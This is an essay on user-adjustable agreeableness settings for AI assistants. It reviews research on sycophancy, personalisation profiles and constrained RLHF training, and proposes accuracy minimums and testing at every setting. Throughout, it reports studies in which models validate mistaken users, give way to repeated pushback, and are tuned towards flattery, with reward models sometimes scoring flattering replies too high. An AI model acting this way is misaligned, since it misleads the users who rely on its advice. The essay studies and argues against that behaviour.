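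A setting can also outlast the reason for choosing it. Someone might turn up a model's agreeableness for company in the evening and ask the next morning whether to stop taking a medicine. Ideally, the setting would have less influence on the answer about the medicine. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose on average by about as much on high-stakes messages (6.99 percentage points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.94 points). A profile is not a setting, but the result gives little reason to expect that models would disregard a setting when more is at stake.

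Users may also have no way to notice what a setting does to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no instructions. They tested each version on common misconceptions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the one without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

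Nearly 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Someone who tried both could be equally satisfied with them and not notice a 51-point drop in accuracy under pressure. The strongly sycophantic version is an extreme case, because its instructions put agreement ahead of accuracy. The finished emails were also about equally good in all four groups.

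Individual weights also remove the moderating effect of other people's preferences. Suppose 20 people want a weight of 0.6 on agreeableness, 50 want 0.3 and 30 want 0.1. Using the invented scores from the reward-mixing example, with β at 0.1, one model trained on the average weight of 0.3 gives the man with the houseplants the flattering reply 8% of the time. With a separate model for each weight, the rates are 68%, 8% and just under 1%. The average rises to about 18%, and the 20 people who wanted the most agreeableness receive 76% of the flattering replies.

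Total flattery rises here because flattery grows much faster between weights of 0.3 and 0.6 than it shrinks between 0.3 and 0.1. If it changed at a constant rate, individual weights would redistribute flattery without adding any. Whether user control increases sycophancy overall therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve relating flattery to weight.

Friends and family can still correct a person whose assistant won't. But in one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic AI felt more strongly than others that they had talked it through enough. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those given the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from people close to them. Both effects were small compared with a neutral AI, at about a quarter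 and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively.

The argument changes when the person who sets the weights has power over others. A chief executive with 2,000 employees might turn up her assistant's agreeableness because it keeps objecting to a merger. Her staff already have reasons not to contradict her, but the assistant had no job to lose. If it now endorses a bad merger, she may lose a bonus, while hundreds of employees who didn't choose the setting may lose their jobs. A count of bad replies per user would not reflect this wider harm, because it treats her like any other user.

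She might also choose the setting for everyone in the company. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues expect developers to personalise models for organisations as well as individuals. An employee who privately asked an assistant about the merger might then get the same agreeable answer. This argument relies on reasoning about incentives, because none of the experiments described here studied people who make decisions for others.

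### The case against concentration

A chosen weight is visible and easy to reverse, and the chief executive's board could ask what setting she uses. People have less control over what an assistant has stored about them. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers found users had less say over this stored information than technology companies had promised.

Hidden profiles may even have encouraged flattery. The Decoder reports an account of ChatGPT's memory feature that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, posted on X. He says the original plan was to let users see and edit the profiles ChatGPT had written about them, but users reacted badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden. He says this sensitivity also led to a round of extremely sycophantic training. If this one person's account is accurate, people received flattery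 because they disliked criticism, although none of them had asked for a flattering assistant.

Tolety and colleagues argue more generally that personalising models by optimising for users' approval will almost inevitably make them sycophantic. This objection applies more to learning weights from ratings than to letting people choose them. They count a thumbs-up as explicit control, alongside settings and direct instructions, but that seems wrong, because a person who likes one reply hasn't asked for every later reply to resemble it.

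Users can also choose bluntness, as 30 do in the example, and demand for extra sycophancy may be limited. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or without talking to one.

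The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push those choices further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points and the moderating effect weakened, but people still didn't end up significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

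Several results are direct evidence against the risk being concentrated. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. They weren't more likely to ask for AI advice on the tasks where it pushed them further towards their leanings. AI advice moderated people who used AI at least weekly more than it moderated others, so the heaviest users were not the most susceptible. The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of tasks, because few people care as much about dividing an experimental portfolio as about a business they have dreamed of starting.

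These findings may not conflict with the experiment in which 54.6% picked sycophantic AI, because the studies compared different versions. People in that experiment chose among a version that affirmed them, one that argued with them and one with validating language removed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one that was more sycophantic than any they found on the market. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about equally and the objective one lower. All three results would make sense if people want roughly as much agreement as current assistants give them.

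If that is right, few people would choose the 30% setting in the example, and fewer than 30 might choose the 5% one. Most would stay close to the default, which the developer picks. Lowering the default's rate from 10% to 8% would remove 100 bad replies from the 50 people who never touched the control. The developer also sets the control's range. If the most agreeable setting had a rate of 15% and the default stayed at 10%, the average across all 100 people would be 9.5%, slightly lower than before anyone had a choice.

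### Where the pressure to agree comes from

Recent work suggests that a good deal of sycophancy comes from developers' decisions. If it came mainly from what users prefer, objective weights would give each user control over its main cause.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Before a model learns from preferences, it usually goes through instruction tuning, in which it imitates example replies. On all three benchmarks, the instruction-tuned versions were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the versions that had gone through preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had also seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples.

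Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than people's preferences. They acknowledge that preferences could still be involved, because many of the instruction examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training. Preferred replies also activated the models' internal direction for sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did in all three families.

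A rewarded soup starts from an instruction-tuned model, so a user who sets the weight on agreeableness to zero still gets whatever sycophancy that model already had, unless another reward trains against it. This includes any sycophancy that came from the developer's choice of examples.

Preference data doesn't show a general wish for flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at cases where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the more validating reply beat the less validating one by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries, it lost by 2.3 points. People's apparent preferences therefore depend partly on whom the developer asks and how.

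Their second experiment is the clearest warning for anyone building an agreeableness reward. They picked 20 attractive values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies. A language model then wrote grading instructions for each value without any mention of sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

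They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of instructions, and another copy on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the others 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and the average difference grew throughout training. The researchers had chosen these values to produce an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions, so the result shows how the mistake can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. A user who turned up "supportiveness" would see only the word, while the developer would have written the instructions that taught the model what it meant.

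The largest effect came from personalisation. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across the 14 models. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's own profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, so the developer's choice of where to place the profile also matters.

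But the models differed from one another far more than any one model changed when given a profile. Without personalisation, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. If settings have effects of a similar size to profiles, choosing the wrong assistant could leave a user much worse off than choosing the wrong setting on a good one.

The results for openness also complicate the claim that personalisation concentrates sycophancy. After a long conversation that matched the user's persona, the sycophancy rate rose from 14.0% to 16.8% for users who invited disagreement, but barely changed for users who seemed closed to it (34.2% to 34.3%). The gap between the two groups narrowed because the model became less likely to correct the users who were more open to correction.

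### Profiles, memory and the assistant's role

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers gave five models a student's history, or a short memory profile extracted from it, and asked for advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

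Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time with no history, and the memory profiles raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profiles, may have mattered more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic even after long conversations that contained nothing about the user.

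How accurately a model inferred a student's personality made no significant difference to these results. But models reflected a student's political views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when they had inferred those views correctly. This kind of sycophancy could concentrate among people who reveal the most about their views, whatever setting they choose.

The effect of a profile also depends on what the assistant is doing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared replies from nine models with and without a randomly chosen user profile. Another model judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality. If it picked the reply written with the profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference.

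| Task | Quality | Profile version showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% |
| Debate, when the user disagrees | Openness to the user's position | 72.6% |

When the models gave personal advice, a profile made them warmer and also more likely to question how the user had described the problem. In a debate, it made them more willing to accept the other side's view. Models were also more open towards users whose profiles suggested that they wanted validation. This concentrates the risk even when users haven't chosen any settings, because the models infer who would like agreement and agree with them more.

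The same assistant could therefore treat the chief executive differently depending on whether she asks it for advice about the merger or argues with it. But all the users in these tests were simulated, and Kelley and Riedl warn that real people may mistake a warm, hedged reply for agreement.

Profiles and memory differ from chosen weights. A profile describes a person, and a model may infer from it that they want agreement, whereas a user who puts weight on agreeableness is asking for it, however vaguely. A profile and a weight could also conflict, as when a saved memory in ChatGPT overrides a chosen style. None of these studies varied both together, so the 6.97 points can't be taken as an estimate of a slider's effect. The studies do show that users can get personalised sycophancy without touching a slider, and Penn State's account of the Jain study lists more user control over personal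 context among the possible remedies.

### Who answers for a chosen setting

Giving users a control makes them partly responsible for how they use it. If a user reads that a setting will make his assistant hide bad news, picks it anyway and then loses money, he has less to complain about than someone who received the same flattery by default. This holds only if he knows what the setting does, has a reasonable alternative and can change his mind.

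The first condition is the hardest to meet. If a setting called "warm" also makes the assistant give in to mistaken users, a person who wanted only a kinder tone has not agreed to the loss of accuracy. The developer could have measured that loss before release, while the user would need many conversations and a source of right answers to detect it. The developer may also profit if agreeable replies keep people using the product.

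One party can also become more responsible for a harm without the other becoming less so. A driver who speeds is at fault, and so is a manufacturer that fitted a faulty speedometer. In the 100-user example, the 20 people chose the agreeable setting, but the developer decided that it should exist, trained the reward behind it and offered it with a rate of 30%. User control may well concentrate some of the harm, but that doesn't show that responsibility shifts to the users.

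### Considered and momentary wishes

So far each user has had one wish, but people often want different things at different times. Suppose that on a quiet Sunday the man sets his assistant to be blunt, because he knows he gets carried away. On Thursday, after a bad day at work, he writes, "Just tell me the boxes are going to work." The assistant can't follow both Sunday's setting and Thursday's request.

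Kelley and Riedl built a test for conflicts of this kind, GoalPref-Bench, with 250 scenarios that set a long-term goal against an immediate preference. For example, someone might want to avoid injury but also want the hardest possible workout today. One copy of a Qwen model gave advice in line with the goal while another copy, playing the user, argued for the preference over ten rounds. The adviser gave in more often as the rounds went on, and more often still when the user's arguments drew on invented personal experience. The user's profile alone made no significant difference. A model that at first followed the man's Sunday wish might therefore abandon it by the end of a long conversation on Thursday.

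Some evidence suggests that people want different things from AI when they think about it in general than when they are using it. In the first experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people said emotional support and validation mattered much less from an AI than from someone close to them, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. Yet in the later experiment, most people picked the affirming version. Naveed and Fain point to an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than for any other value in AI.

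This doesn't make the general wish the wiser one. It is easy to say in a survey that you value truthfulness, and people may say it because they feel they ought to. People can also put more thought into a request in the moment than into a setting. The man, for example, might have picked "blunt" in two seconds because it was at the top of the list.

On Thursday, much of the conflict disappears if the assistant separates tone from judgement. It can be gentle, talk about his day and leave the sums until the morning. It only has to choose between his wishes if he insists on hearing that the boxes will make money. In that case, it seems better to follow his earlier wish for candour, because he made it with moments like this in mind and he still loses £3 on every box. The assistant should change its verdict if he has found cheaper plants, but not because he is in a bad mood.

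The earlier wish shouldn't always take priority, though. If someone turns agreeableness up after careful thought and later asks, "Honestly, should I worry about this mole?", the later request should override the setting. In both cases, the person has asked for an honest judgement at some point and hasn't received any new reason to do without one. Giving people a correction, even an unwanted one, lets them decide whether to take it into account, which they can't do if it is withheld.

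Unwanted corrections can also do harm. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues label a message, they record the possible harm from wrongly challenging the user, such as discouraging a correct medical decision, as well as from wrongly agreeing. Candour therefore has to include admitting uncertainty, or a blunt assistant could do as much damage as a flattering one. Timing matters too. If the man has already closed his business and paid his debts, he may want comfort, and hearing about the £3 again would not help him.

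This is a problem for the argument that a chosen setting is safe because it is easy to reverse. Being able to switch from blunt to agreeable in a few seconds lets the man correct a mistake quickly, but it also lets him abandon on Thursday night the resolution he made on Sunday. Making the switch harder would protect the resolution, but it would also make bad choices harder to undo. For decisions that affect only him, it seems reasonable to let him switch. The chief executive's case is different because her employees would suffer most of the consequences of her mistakes, and even a carefully considered wish for reassurance gives her no right to give up frank advice on their behalf.

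## Keeping accuracy out of the trade-off

The man with the houseplant boxes may want to decide how gently an assistant tells him about his £3 loss without also deciding whether it tells him. He can't do that if accuracy is one term in a weighted sum, because a reply that leaves out the loss can still score highest if it is agreeable enough. The developer can instead set a minimum for accuracy, so that the user's weights affect only the choice among policies that meet it.

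### A minimum instead of a weight

Let h(x,y) be a response's score on the quality to protect, and m the minimum. For a user with objective weights μ, the developer solves

maximise E[Σᵢ μᵢrᵢ(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[h(x,y)] ≥ m.

Training algorithms can't easily follow a "subject to" rule directly, so developers usually turn it into an adjustable penalty, using a formula called a Lagrangian:

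L(π,ν) = E[Σᵢ μᵢrᵢ(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + ν(E[h(x,y)] − m), with ν ≥ 0.

The algorithm adjusts the policy π to raise L and the multiplier ν to lower it. If the average of h falls below m, the last bracket is negative and the algorithm lowers L by raising ν, which makes h count for more in the next round of training. If the average is above m, ν shrinks towards zero. The multiplier therefore acts as an extra weight on h, which the algorithm sets during training and the user can't change.

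In the three-reply example, helpfulness can stand in for accuracy, with every reply required to score at least 0.6. The candid reply scores 0.9, the softened one 0.7 and the flattering one 0.3, so the man can't get the flattering reply at any setting. With his bluntness weight at 0.2, the softened reply wins at every agreeableness weight from 0.40 up to the maximum of 0.80, whereas without the minimum score it won only between 0.40 and 0.475. He can round his agreeableness weight up to 0.5 and still get the kind, honest reply he wanted.

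But the formula sets a minimum only for the average reply, which is much weaker than a minimum for every reply. The table shows what the assistant would do at an agreeableness weight of 0.6, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three replies equal probability.

| Rule | Candid | Softened | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| Average helpfulness of at least 0.6 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
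| Helpfulness of at least 0.6 in every reply | 23% | 77% | 0% |

With the average rule, very helpful replies make up for flattering ones, so the man still has a 36% chance of hearing that his idea is wonderful. Raising the average minimum to about 0.79 would cut this to 5%, but the assistant would then give him the candid reply 55% of the time, even though he had asked for agreeableness.

Applying the minimum to an average over all users protects people who choose the most agreeable settings even less. Suppose again that 20 people choose an agreeableness weight of 0.6, 50 choose 0.3 and 30 choose 0.1, and each group has its own model. Average helpfulness is 0.44, 0.79 and 0.87 respectively, and 0.74 overall. The overall average meets a minimum of 0.6 without the multiplier, but the 20 people in the first group still get flattery 68% of the time.

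The developer therefore has to enforce the minimum separately at each setting, using a different multiplier ν for each. To keep average helpfulness at 0.6 in this example, ν must be 0 when the agreeableness weight is 0.3, 0.29 when it is 0.6, and 0.73 when it is 0.8.

### Constrained training since 2023

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Safe RLHF* to limit harmful replies. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximised the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Their stated goal was to keep every reply within the limit, but they settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They could tighten the limit to make harmful replies rarer.

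The researchers trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The constraint was not the only cause of this drop, because from the second round the researchers also trained on prompts that had made the previous model respond harmfully.

A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on harmfulness, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models less helpful and less harmless than the constrained model.

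Their way of collecting data would also suit agreeableness. Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. When they had to give a single overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. A developer could similarly ask annotators to judge separately whether a reply reaches the right verdict and how kindly it does so.

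Later papers build on Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also take images.

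*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) may fit user-set weights better, because it leaves the model frozen and balances reward against cost during generation. Such a system could in principle look up a different multiplier each time the user moved a slider, although the method is designed to control harm, not to serve individual settings. The same paper describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which would address the problem in the table above, where good replies made up for bad ones.

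### When the accuracy score is wrong

A minimum applies to the score h, which usually comes from another reward model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes such models' errors to the limited comparisons they are trained on, which can make their scores unreliable for responses unlike those in the training data.

If the helpfulness model mistakenly gave the flattering reply 0.65, that reply would pass the minimum of 0.6 and win again at high agreeableness weights. Training would also tend to find such errors, because with a high weight on agreeableness, the best policy gives up as much helpfulness as the minimum allows and so favours replies that score just over 0.6. One of these might read, "What a wonderful idea, and you can fine-tune the pricing as you go." A reward model could score that as mentioning the problem, though the man would not learn from it that he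 loses money on every box.

Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.62% of replies as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Accuracy is probably harder to score than harm. To give the flattering reply a lower score, a model would have to detect that £23 is more than £20, and many business plans contain mistakes that are harder to detect.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to deal with faulty rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. As either reward rose, an independent measure of quality improved at first and then declined. They called the turning point the "proxy point" and trained the model to reach it on both rewards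 without going past it.

This beat training on a fixed weighted sum, but moving the targets 10% lower or higher made the results worse. The proxy points also shifted when the researchers considered both rewards together, because the rewards were correlated. For an assistant with user-set weights, the equivalent would be a minimum for accuracy and a ceiling on the agreeableness reward, since very high agreeableness scores may mostly reflect flattery.

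Finding the proxy points requires some trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues averaged several automatic measures of text quality, and they acknowledge that all the methods they compared need at least a little access to the true goal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tried the approach with a learned reward model and located the turning point using a second, "gold" model. For honest advice, the developer would need people to regularly check a sample of replies, including some from the most agreeable settings.

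### Why merging can break a minimum

Even if the developer solves these problems and trains an agreeable model and a blunt one that both meet the minimum accuracy, a merge of the two may not. It will meet the minimum on average if it is at least as accurate as a random choice between the two models, as linear mode connectivity requires. But Shi and colleagues' merged Llama 2 models did worse than such a choice on harmlessness and humour, so a developer can't assume the condition will hold for accuracy.

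A small example shows how the minimum can fail. Suppose a model corrects a mistake by multiplying two parameters, one in an early layer that detects the mistake and one in a later layer that reports it. The agreeable and blunt models have learned to do this along different routes through the network. Each model has both parameters at 1 on its own route and at 0 on the other, so both models correct mistakes with strength 1 × 1 = 1.

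Merging the models half and half gives each route two parameters of 0.5, so each route has a strength of 0.25 and the two together have 0.5. If the minimum is 0.6, both original models pass and the merged one fails. In general, the combined strength is λ² + (1 − λ)², which is below 0.6 for any λ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A developer who tested only the two ends of the slider would approve the slider, and users who chose the middle would get an assistant less likely to correct them than either original.

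Real networks have many overlapping routes and may do better or worse than this. Besides testing merged models at many settings, the developer could apply the minimum to each reply before the user sees it. A separate checker could have the assistant rewrite any reply that omits an important problem. This would protect every reply rather than just the average, but it would slow the assistant down and would work only as well as the checker.

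### Limits on the controls

A developer can also restrict the settings themselves. The table compares five ways to do this. No study described here has tested them on an agreeableness control, so their advantages and drawbacks are partly guesswork.

| Limit | What it does | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Capped range | Stops the slider before flattery takes over | High settings, even for harmless uses |
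| Tone-only control | Changes the wording and keeps the verdict | A standing way to ask for encouragement without correction |
| Yielding when stakes are high | Reduces the weight on agreeableness for medical questions, for example | Control in the conversations that may matter most |
| Warning | Shows measured error rates next to each setting | A moment's attention |
| Periodic review | Asks every few months whether to keep the setting | Some peace, and the setting itself if no answer means a reset |

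A cap is the simplest limit, but it is hard to set. In the three-reply example, a cap of 0.475 would stop the flattering reply from having the highest total, but at β = 0.1 the assistant would still flatter the man 38% of the time. The right cap also depends on the other sliders. If he set bluntness to 0 instead of 0.2, the flattering reply would get the highest total at 0.50. A cap would also remove harmless settings for someone who only wants an enthusiastic companion for discussing films.

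A tone-only control comes closest to what the man wants. The developer would train agreeableness on pairs of replies that give the same verdict in different tones. Isley and colleagues' rewrites suggest this is possible, although telling models to be more receptive also changed their verdicts. The control would take away little that most people would knowingly choose. If he wanted only comfort, he could still ask for it in the conversation.

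People may already expect their settings to give way in serious cases. Guan and colleagues note that a user might want professional answers to technical questions and empathetic ones in casual conversation, but that most existing systems treat preferences as constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may need to withhold stored profiles, or summarise them differently, when a task calls for correction.

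The developer would probably have to write this rule by hand, because a model wouldn't reliably learn it from ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable replies grew from 7.8 percentage points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The system would also need a way to recognise high stakes, and a question about houseplant boxes might look like a hobby until the man mentions leaving his job. Users lose less autonomy if the rule protects only the verdict. A frightened patient could then keep the gentle tone they chose and still get an accurate answer.

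Warnings leave every setting available. A label might read, "At this setting, the assistant agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time, compared with 10% at the default." People probably couldn't discover this for themselves, since Naveed and Fain's participants were about as satisfied with a strongly sycophantic model as with an ordinary one. But the developer has to measure the rates first, and many people will skip the label.

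A periodic review would catch settings that users no longer need. It would work best if it came at a quiet moment rather than during an argument and showed the user two replies to the same question, one at the current setting and one at the default. If the user ignores the review, the developer must either keep a setting the user may have forgotten or override one they may still want. Keeping it seems fairer if the assistant also has an accuracy minimum, because a forgotten setting can then do less damage.

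### Who sets the limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers of rules for personalised models. In the top tier, the model provider blocks content that is very likely to be illegal. In the middle tier, the provider or the application developer can add restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics. Users set their preferences in the bottom tier and can't override the tiers above. The paper suggests that users might have complete freedom over tone and style, which carry few risks.

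Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, revised this into legal bounds, bounds that each organisation chooses, and a "zone of personalised alignment" inside both. They list greater autonomy as a benefit of personalisation, and sycophancy as part of the risk that models will reinforce users' biases. Guan and colleagues similarly treat honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness as constraints, and have the system optimise personal preferences within them.

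A minimum for accuracy would usually belong in the middle tier, since it is legal to praise a bad business plan. That leaves the decision to companies, and the 2023 paper offers no principles for assigning rules to tiers. Agreeableness is especially hard to place because a single slider may change both the tone of a response, which is the user's to choose, and its verdict, which affects accuracy.

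The tiers also let an employer such as the chief executive set rules for her staff. To keep those rules from weakening the advice her employees get, the model's provider would have to set the accuracy minimum itself and not let business customers lower it. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do what harms no one else. Under that principle, the man with the houseplants would have a fairly strong claim to choose his own setting, and the chief executive would have a much weaker claim to choose one for her staff.

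Written rules may not change how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should act, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company concluded that it needed strong tests to check whether models meet its stated goals. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users in trials seem happy with the model.

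### Testing every setting

If users set the weights, a developer would need to run such tests at every setting on offer. Four controls with three levels each give 81 combinations, as ChatGPT's four Characteristics already do. Including its seven styles would raise this to 567. Four sliders with 11 steps each would allow 14,641 combinations. Offering fewer steps therefore makes complete testing much more practical, and users lose only some precision.

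The test would send the assistant the same messages at every combination. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method is a good basis for this. A language model sorts each reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and checks that type against the label on the user's claim. The model's results matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Sending all 3,298 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages at 81 combinations would produce about 267,000 replies.

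The developer should report both inappropriate agreement, the share of mistaken claims that the assistant fails to challenge, and inappropriate pushback, the share of sound claims that it challenges strongly. Suppose these rates are 18% and 3% in a warm setting, and 5% and 16% in a blunt one. Both settings average 10.5%, but users are more likely to go ahead with a bad plan in the warm setting and to be talked out of a good one in the blunt setting.

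Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their messages to draw out unwarranted agreement, so a fair test of pushback would need more messages where the user is right, such as the man's plan with costs of £13 a box.

A developer could estimate each control's separate effect from as few as nine well-chosen combinations, but only by assuming that the effects add together. They may not, because extra warmth might do little harm at the default level of bluntness and much more when the user also turns bluntness down. Testing all 81 combinations on a smaller set of messages would reveal such cases, and the developer could then test the worst ones more thoroughly.

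The follow-up should use new messages, because some settings will look bad by chance. Even if none of the 80 other combinations differed from the default, about four would appear different at the usual 5% significance level.

Each combination should then have to meet a limit on both rates, since an average over all 81 could hide a few very sycophantic settings. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw the settings that fail, and publish the rates for the rest as warnings. The developer needs to repeat the test after every update, because the same slider position may produce different behaviour in the new model.
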